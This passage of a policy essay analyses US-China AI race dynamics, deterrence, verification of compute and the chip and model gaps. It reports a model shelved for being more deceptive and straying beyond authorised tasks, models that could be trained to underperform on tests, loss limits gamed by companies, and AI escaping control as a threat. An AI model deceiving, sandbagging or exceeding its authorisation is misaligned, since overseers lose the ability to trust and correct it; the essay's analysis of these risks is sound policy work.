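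This is a serious objection to relying on a lead in AI for deterrence, because a lead protects a country only if it can control its AI. Aschenbrenner would use part of the lead to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that for this to work, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting American terms or disarm China with acceptable losses. Washington would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign of that in an administration that talks of "global AI dominance".

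### Evidence on control in late 2026

In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of its safeguards or training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, a race to make them more capable would steadily remove that protection.

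A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

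Both sides can use this case. One of the best-resourced developers in the world could not make a model behave well enough on schedule. But it found the problem in testing and held the model back despite intense competition. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the pause was short. Neither case is direct evidence about superintelligence, but together they suggest that developers were still struggling to control, or even assess, much weaker systems.

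### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take a different approach. They do not try to prove that superintelligence would bring decisive power. They argue that anyone who believes it would has good reason not to race for it. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
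2. States understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first.
3. A nuclear power that sees a rival close to such an advantage may therefore attack the rival's project or steal its results.
4. An AI able to overpower great powers would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and it would probably have improved too fast for its developers to learn how to control it.
5. The few people in charge of such an AI could also overpower their own country's institutions.
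6. Racing makes these dangers worse, because it requires speed and secrecy.
7. A state that accepts the first two claims should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race.

The argument that pursuing a decisive advantage risks provoking an attack is fairly strong. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might avoid one. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race against it. The United States might keep its project secret, but it could hardly hide the data centres, the electricity use and the movements of researchers. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety. Better security does not remove the risk of attack either, because a rival that cannot steal the AI has more reason to attack the project.

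This shows that an attack would be tempting, but not that it would happen. The RAND researchers who studied preventive attack thought war unlikely, and a state that puts survival first must also fear American retaliation.

Losing control of an AI stronger than any army would plainly be a catastrophe. Whether such a loss is likely depends on how fast AI improves. Katzke and Futerman reason that only a sudden leap could give one state a decisive advantage, because other states could keep up or intervene if progress were gradual. But a state with far more chips might pull ahead steadily while its rivals hesitated, and it would then have more time to work on control.

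The argument is strongest against Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win such a race. It is much weaker against people who want a lasting lead in chips and ordinary AI but don't believe there is a point at which one side wins for good. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Amodei is in between, since he fears a runaway lead but now wants legal limits on the AI self-improvement that might produce one.

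The argument also doesn't show that racing is self-defeating when the other side will race anyway. Katzke and Futerman give a counterexample. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Suppose it also thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, whether or not China kept control of it. A self-interested US government would build it, because 10% is less than 20%. Even imperfect inspections could change that decision if they lowered its estimate of the chance that China would build superintelligence to below 10%.

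### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will race. They think this because even a state that raced alone could provoke an attack or lose control of its AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

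The difference determines how confident a state must be in its rival. Let *a* be the value to a state if both sides hold back, *b* if it races alone, *c* if it holds back alone and *d* if both race. Let *p* be the probability, in its view, that the rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth *ap* + *c*(1 − *p*) and racing is worth *bp* + *d*(1 − *p*). If a state prefers racing to being left behind, it should hold back only when

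*p* ≥ (*d* − *c*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*))

If the denominator is zero or negative, no amount of trust is enough. The first three rows of the table use values from *Against racing to AGI*. The first row reflects the view of those who want to race, the second adds the dangers of a race, and the third also includes doubts that the winner would gain decisive power.

| Assumptions | Both hold back (*a*) | Race alone (*b*) | Hold back alone (*c*) | Both race (*d*) | Smallest *p* for restraint |
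|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | none |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Also doubting decisive power | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |

The numbers in *Against racing to AGI* are illustrative, and only their order is meant to matter. Its two corrections alone are not enough to make restraint safe. A state would still need to be certain that its rival would hold back, and even then it would only be indifferent between racing and restraint. The paper therefore considers measures that could change the incentives, such as enforcement. If penalties lowered the value of being the only one to race from 3 to 2, a state would need only a 50% chance that its rival would hold back.

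Katzke and Futerman assume that a state would gain little by racing alone, so in their model states need much less trust to hold back. That assumption may be wrong, because a state with no close competitor could take its time over safety, although it might still provoke an attack. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be 50% confident that its rival would hold back, up from 11%. At a payoff of 11, no level of confidence would justify holding back.

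The size of the lead matters too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The temptation to race is greatest when the states are nearly level. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause. Between these extremes there can be a trust dilemma, or what the paper calls "Subversion", in which the leader pauses because it is comfortably ahead and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

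Advocates of a coalition lead could draw some support from this model, since a comfortable lead makes it easier for the leader to be careful, though it does not make the follower careful. Roussel and colleagues believe a mutual pause is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control is growing. Much of their evidence comes from Western experts and the American public, and it reveals little about what Chinese leaders think. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads and which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

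### What China says and whether it is racing

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their political system. It opposes forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' progress and using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. A coalition that withholds chips from China and admits members by their political values is very close to what the initiative opposes. China would gain if the chip controls ended, but its fear of containment may still be sincere.

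Some Chinese writing now describes the danger of losing control of AI much as Tegmark does. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI self-improvement, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

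An essay in *Qiushi* is not official policy, but the journal carries the Party's authority, so it is now harder to argue that Beijing dismisses the danger as science fiction. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion has more reason to want limits on AI, but also more reason to fear that a rival will reach one first.

Analysts disagree about whether China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. *Against racing to AGI* adds that researchers still move between countries and that many developers publish their models for anyone to download. On the other side, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, points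 out that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence along with more than $53 billion of investment.

Alibaba's plan shows that a large Chinese company wants superintelligence, or wants investors to think it does, but not that the government has made winning a race its priority. The evidence against a race is also weaker than it looks, because a country short of chips might compete openly and cheaply until it had enough of them to race. Rendall and colleagues mainly argue that an American race could push China into one, and that argument doesn't depend on knowing Beijing's intentions.

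### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) was hopeful that AI would have a more practical place in the two countries' strategic dialogue. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the newly announced channels for talks would achieve. By September, the two sides had signed no agreement on AI, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

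The Washington summit that month produced more definite results. The two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They still disagreed about limits on the technology. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs.

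Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that the United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. Trump also spoke against global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

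| Meeting | Reported result on AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | New channels for dialogue | The two sides signed nothing on AI |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents, and faster work on military crisis communications | Both governments announced it as a political commitment |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | Bessent described the military pledge, but neither side explained how it would work |

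None of these results is a binding treaty or limits the AI that either country may build. The incident channel is probably the most useful, because it addresses the risk of war by mistake. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese systems on their own, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack, though Beijing might not believe it.

The military pledge is hard to assess. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had said how the pledge would work. Bessent's words, quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), rule out autonomy only for "major military actions". Under that wording, a general could personally order an invasion and leave autonomous drones to carry it out.

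The summits may have made an accidental war less likely, but they gave neither government much reason to believe the other was holding back on superintelligence. In the earlier inequality, they did little to lower S, what a state expects to lose by holding back. None of the reported results dealt with a government's use of AI against its own people.

### Restraint without leverage

Critics reply that when nobody can check whether a promise is being kept, the side most willing to break it benefits. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute warned that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The "Subversion" case that Roussel and colleagues present shows how this could happen, because in it a cautious leader loses ground to a reckless follower. Amodei's rule that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead is meant to prevent this.

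Most supporters of restraint accept that it has to be mutual. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. It argues that no country could ever be that certain, because each side's behaviour affects the other's. It also calls for verification and strong enforcement, but admits that few people have proposed enforcement measures likely to work against a major power. Severe economic sanctions are the obvious starting point, but the United States and China could both withstand a good deal of economic pressure if they thought their survival was at stake.

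Katzke and Futerman are less worried about enforcement. They think the fear of conflict might be enough to keep states to an agreement. But that fear is a form of deterrence, similar to the threat behind MAIM. Restraint that depends on this fear has the same weakness, because each state must be able to see a violation in time and be willing to act on it.

Much of the remaining disagreement with Amodei is about chip controls, which he would keep during any talks with Beijing. Keeping them would preserve the American lead if the talks failed, but it would also mean Washington could not trade them for anything. Offering to lift some of them in exchange for inspections would give China a reason to hold back. But the United States would lose part of its lead if China cheated, so the offer makes sense only if the inspections would catch cheating early.

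An agreement might also work only for a limited time. As training methods improve, developers will need less hardware for a given capability, and Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run many actors could build superintelligence with widely available chips. A pause would then have to cover more and more actors, or researchers would have to use the time it provided to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

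Rendall and colleagues therefore especially emphasise sharing safety research, which a state can do without waiting for a treaty. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it was safer if both sides had them.

Sharing AI safety research with a rival is less straightforward than sharing locks for nuclear warheads. The locks do not help a government control its citizens, but a method that makes AI reliably obey its operators would also help a dictator who wanted to replace his police and soldiers with AI. *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that solving the problem of AI takeover could make catastrophic misuse more likely.

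## Can states see how far a rival's AI has come?

An agreement to hold back and a threat of sabotage both depend on each side knowing what the other is doing. A red line is useful only if a state can detect a crossing in time to act. Even a severe threat may not deter a rival that expects not to be caught in time.

Detection limits q, the rival's estimate of the chance that the threat will work, because the defender must notice in time, respond, and succeed. Suppose the rival sees a 90% chance that the defender would respond after noticing, and a 90% chance that the response would succeed. If deterring the rival takes a q of 67%, the rival must believe the chance of detection is a little over 80%. If it takes 95%, even certain detection is not enough, because q can be no higher than 90% of 90%, or 81%.

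False alarms weaken deterrence too, since a state gains less by holding back if others may attack it anyway. Let f be the chance that a state which holds back suffers a mistaken attack, at the same cost C. Holding back is then worth −S − fC, and the earlier condition becomes

q ≥ (G + S + fC) / (G + C)

If the gain is 100, the loss is 50 and waiting loses nothing, a 20% chance of a mistaken attack raises the required q from 67% to 73%, and a 50% chance raises it to 83%.

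### What outsiders can see

Satellites can photograph large data centres during construction. The sites use a lot of power and give off heat that infrared sensors can detect. Chip sales also leave records, though smuggling makes chip counts less reliable. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended in a 2026 report that American intelligence agencies use such evidence to track foreign computing power, much as they track fissile material to help international nuclear inspectors.

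Released models are even easier to study. Rivals can test them, and can run them on their own machines if the developer publishes the weights, as Chinese companies often do.

It is much harder to tell whether a data centre's chips are serving customers or training a new model. A company can keep its best model to itself for as long as it likes. Copying a model through distillation requires no unusual facility, and the company whose model is being copied is probably the only outsider that could notice. A developer might also spread a training run over several sites so that none stood out, although it would still need the chips and the electricity.

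Better algorithms may be the hardest advance to detect, because they can exist as a few files and the knowledge of a small team. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one score, measures their effect as "software efficiency", or how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. A state that only counts its rival's chips will therefore underestimate the rival's progress, by an amount that changes over time.

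Even public evidence of AI progress can be hard to interpret. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April 2026, represented at least half a year's normal progress in two months. Anthropic's testing suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, faster trend, but IFP notes that, as of August, Epoch AI's independent testing showed no recent acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* identifies a clearer acceleration from April 2024, but only in hindsight, by comparing two years of scores with the two years before. Intelligence agencies would have to judge within weeks whether a rival's progress had sped up, without being able to test its models.

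### Arnold's objection to MAIM

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that these blind spots could defeat MAIM, the scheme of mutual sabotage threats. He thinks its designers rely too much on watching compute, chips and data centres. Progress could depend just as much on new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning more from less data.

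Arnold's main example of surprise is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than frontier models required in the United States. Arnold quotes a report in *The Cipher Brief*, a security publication, that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

The DeepSeek case shows that hardware can be a poor guide to what a developer will achieve. It is weaker evidence that a state could hide a bid for dominance, because DeepSeek published the model and anyone could examine it immediately. The model also did not put China ahead. Arnold's other examples are hypothetical.

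He adds that there are many places to watch, since at least a dozen American companies were developing frontier models when he wrote, some at several sites. He thinks China can monitor American companies more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, because security at American companies is lax, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that faces few limits on counterintelligence at home. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that understates its AI progress.

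Spying can itself raise tensions. An agent who finds out how close a company is to superintelligence may also find out how to build it, and the victim cannot tell which the agent wanted.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI, since they routinely watch its technology even when the stakes are low. They also think that large, hot data centres and lax security make secrecy difficult. This is a good answer to the worry that a state could hide a major project, but it is less convincing about timing. A state could know where every data centre is and still not know whether the AI inside was a month or two years from designing its successors. Spies might find out, but they could lose their access when it was most needed.

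Better security would make states more likely to misjudge a rival's progress. IFP wants American agencies to help AI companies restrict information internally and to "track and mislead" industrial spies, including AI agents. That would protect American secrets, but it might also cause Beijing to misjudge how far American companies have got. Under MAIM, such a mistake could lead to an attack.

### Two ways to be wrong

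A state can miss a real breakout, or it can attack a project that was never a threat. Arnold suggests that American spies might fail to notice that China had adopted a powerful new model architecture. They might also mistake China's stockpiling of advanced chips for a sign that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

The faster a rival's AI advances, the more likely an intelligence agency is to miss a breakout. Suppose a breakout takes a year to become unstoppable, and an agency has a 30% chance each month of recognising it. The agency then has about a 99% chance of recognising it in time. If the breakout takes three months, that chance falls to 66%. To restore the 99% chance, the agency would need a 76% chance each month. Without better sources, it could reach that rate only by accepting weaker evidence, which would cause more false alarms.

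False alarms could outnumber real ones even at a slower pace. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival attempts a breakout. An intelligence agency detects 90% of attempts, but raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without an attempt. Only about a third of its warnings would be correct. To get 90% of them right, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.5%.

Leaders might still act on such a warning. If they think a missed breakout is four times as bad as a mistaken attack, and an attack would certainly work, they should attack whenever the chance of a breakout is above 20%. By that reasoning, even a warning that is wrong two times out of three justifies an attack, because it still means a one-in-three chance of a breakout. Fast progress also leaves less time to recheck the warning and possibly discover the mistake.

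Arnold describes how this could spiral. Each side fears the other will attack if it believes a breakthrough is near, so each has a reason to attack before the other forms that belief. Starting with the mildest responses, as MAIM's designers propose, would make mistakes less harmful, but only if states had time to wait for the rival's reply.

### Compute, capability or automation

A limit on compute is the easiest to check from outside because it concerns physical equipment. It made sense when progress came mainly from scale. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, used 90–99% of total training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now also rely on distillation, data generated by other models, and later training that teaches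 models to reason. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that models can gain ability by reasoning for longer when they answer a question, which a limit on training would not cover.

A fixed compute limit also allows more capable models as software improves. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that takes 100 units of compute today would take 25 in two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would eventually cover a lot of harmless computing.

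A limit on measured capability is closer to what states fear, but enforcing it requires testing models, and outsiders cannot test one that its developer keeps secret. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the relevant tests. Tests also become less useful as models improve, so a treaty that named a particular test would soon need amending. Understanding AI, a newsletter, traces scores on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and the test no longer distinguishes the best models from one another.

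MAIM's designers most want to deter the automation of AI research, which is also the hardest of these to see. AI companies hold the best evidence of it. IFP wants them to publish information such as how much compute goes to experiments that AI designs, how often people review the AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of released ones. Companies disclose little of this today, and IFP does not recommend making disclosure mandatory.

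There may also be no clear moment when the automation of AI research is complete. According to Anthropic's figures from June 2026, which Goldstein reports in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, AI wrote 80% of the company's code, and a typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. Even so, people still directed the research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will come by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR has AI doing more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

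The three lines would probably work best together. Unexplained growth in compute could trigger questions and inspections, and inspectors could then test the models and check how much of the research AI was doing. A state that treated crossing a compute limit as sufficient grounds for sabotage would attack too many ordinary data centres.

### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

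log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

A lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually call the logarithm of perplexity the loss, or the pretraining loss when they measure it after the first stage of training.

Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He also expects current methods of checking models' alignment to get worse. He therefore wants developers to agree to stay within a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

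Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

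Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技) reported the details in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

Kaplan first objects that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

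He also thinks companies could cheat with almost no downside, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. A limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

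Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, roughly estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would not prevent. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a given perplexity has risen about half as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a big slowdown.

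Log-perplexity is also hard to compare across companies because it depends on how each model divides text into tokens, though this problem is easier to solve. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their log-perplexities are 0.69 and 0.56. Only the second would appear to have crossed a limit at 0.68, although it predicts no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion.

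Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support limiting perplexity despite the proposal's faults. They show that a company could easily game a careless version, because a model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, yet could still be extremely capable. Technical auditors would have to look for subtler tricks. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep finding better algorithms without using them, and that progress could then jump if someone stole the algorithms or a company broke the limit.

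The score's main weakness for deterrence between states is that outsiders cannot calculate it. They would need access to the pretrained model, or an auditor whom both Washington and Beijing trusted. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would be better guides to danger, but a foreign government would still have to rely on the company to report them accurately.

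### How states might check

Anthropic, quoted by Goldstein, has described AI training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos". It also noted that earlier systems for verifying arms control took decades to build. IFP thinks a reliable international agreement made today would probably need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. The less intrusive methods it describes are still at an early stage.

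| Method | What it could show | Maturity | General way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Which chips are there and, with enough access, what they are doing | Possible now, but exposes secrets | Move the work elsewhere |
| Metering power and other signals | Whether chips are probably training a model or serving users | Early research | Disguise one kind of work as another, or tamper with the meter |
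| Security features in chips | Whether a claim about a chip's use is true | Related commercial features exist, but need strengthening | Tamper with the chips, or use others without the features |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether declared computations match the records | Early research | Leave the forbidden work out of the records |
| AI inspectors | Whether a site complies, without revealing its secrets | Early research | Give the inspector false or incomplete information |
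| Satellites, spies and chip accounting | Large undeclared data centres | In partial use, with gaps | Disguise or disperse the chips |

Metering is the most direct way to monitor large training runs without seeing the model. Re-running samples of the recorded work can also be effective when the records are complete. If 1% of that work breaks an agreement, re-running 100 random pieces has a 63% chance of catching at least one violation, and re-running 300 has a 95% chance. Sampling cannot detect work done in an undeclared data centre, so the technical methods still depend on intelligence agencies to find such sites.

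AI inspectors would look through sensitive files, report only whether the site had complied, and then have their memory wiped. Both governments would have to trust the inspectors, which would be hard when developers cannot yet be sure how their own models will behave.

IFP says that, by optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Most of the promising methods do not yet have working prototypes. One obstacle is the price of hardware, since a single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. Those are small sums for a government or a leading AI company, so the field could probably grow quickly if either wanted it to. Even with enough money, two rivals would still need time to install the equipment and learn to trust it.

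### Testing whether detection is good enough

IFP proposes a contest under near-real conditions. Each team would get a small cluster, run real AI workloads on it and make mock agreements with the other teams about its use. Prizes would go to teams that cheated without getting caught or proved that another team had cheated. IFP also wants a complete pilot data centre, whose checks intelligence agencies would try to evade.

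Finding hidden sites needs a separate test. An allied government could set up a computing cluster without telling American analysts where it was, then record whether they found it, how long they took and how many other sites they wrongly identified. Small trials alone would not settle whether analysts could find a rival's hidden data centre. A large one is easier to find, but a determined rival would also work harder to hide it.

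The most useful test of MAIM would have analysts estimate the abilities of American companies' unreleased models, and how far those companies had automated their research, using only the kinds of information they can get about China. The companies could then give the true answers to a trusted referee. If the analysts' estimates were often off by six months, they could not reliably time a response to a breakout that took three months.

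Showing that detection was reliable would take many trials. Even 30 tests without a miss would show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate was below about 10%. The tests would also have to include many innocent projects, because an agency that flagged every project would never miss a violation.

A government could run all of these tests in secret, but a rival that did not know the results might still expect to escape detection. Joint tests with China would do more to deter cheating, though each side would also learn where the other's methods fail. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to start preparing verification measures together.

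## Can a lead in chips and models be kept and turned into power?

A coalition with a long lead would need less precise intelligence about its rivals, but at the end of 2026 American models were only months ahead. Whether a lead can deter China therefore depends on whether democracies can lengthen it and whether better AI would give them power that Beijing would recognise and fear.

### The gap in chips

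Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, so its output is a rough guide to how much computing power China can produce for itself. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) multiplies the performance of each chip on the two companies' roadmaps by the number it expects them to make. Its high estimates match those percentages, but they assume that Huawei makes twice as many chips as the highest public forecasts. Its median estimates are under 3% for 2026 and about 1% for 2027.

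Epoch AI got a similar answer by a different method, starting from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, and that Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most about 6% given the uncertainty. Huawei has been using foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

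The gap between the two countries is much smaller than the gap between the two companies, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies use many foreign chips. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that those shares will stay about the same through 2027. Anthropic cites an unnamed study that puts the American advantage at about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its restrictions.

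According to McGuire, the computing power behind a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that continues, and both countries devote the same share of their compute to their largest run, a country with a fifth as much compute would be roughly 13 months behind, and one with an eleventh as much would be roughly 20 months behind. Both figures fall within the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks democracies could lock in, though Anthropic gives no calculation for its estimate.

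Export controls are only part of the reason for the gap. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay around 60% more for compute than they would without controls, and that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. If controls ended and Chinese spending stayed the same, China would get 60% more compute, or about four months of growth at the same rate. The true effect is probably larger, since McGuire thinks Chinese companies invest so little mainly because they cannot buy enough good chips.

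### The gap in models

If compute were all that mattered, Chinese models would be more than a year behind, but most estimates put them closer. Epoch AI bases its estimates on its Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), uses both public tests and tests with secret questions. Other estimates compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. These estimates include the analysis *How far behind are open models?* and work by Britain's AI Security Institute, which The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

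| Estimate | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | 4 months on average |
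| British institute | Open and closed | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed | 8 to 10 months on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |

CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 tests, then checks when American models reached the Chinese model's ability. The result depends heavily on which tests it uses. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on a public maths test, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. Developers can train their models on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are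 probably a better guide.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and many observers concluded that China had closed the gap with America. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, which covers the part of a program that users see. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought the gap could shrink to weeks. Within days, American and British government testers had tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

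A single figure for the American lead therefore hides large differences between abilities. The lead was longer in cyberattack, which matters more for deterrence than web design does. All of these estimates also cover only models that companies have released or let outsiders test. American companies keep stronger models private, but these cannot deter Beijing if it doesn't know about them.

### How the lead leaks

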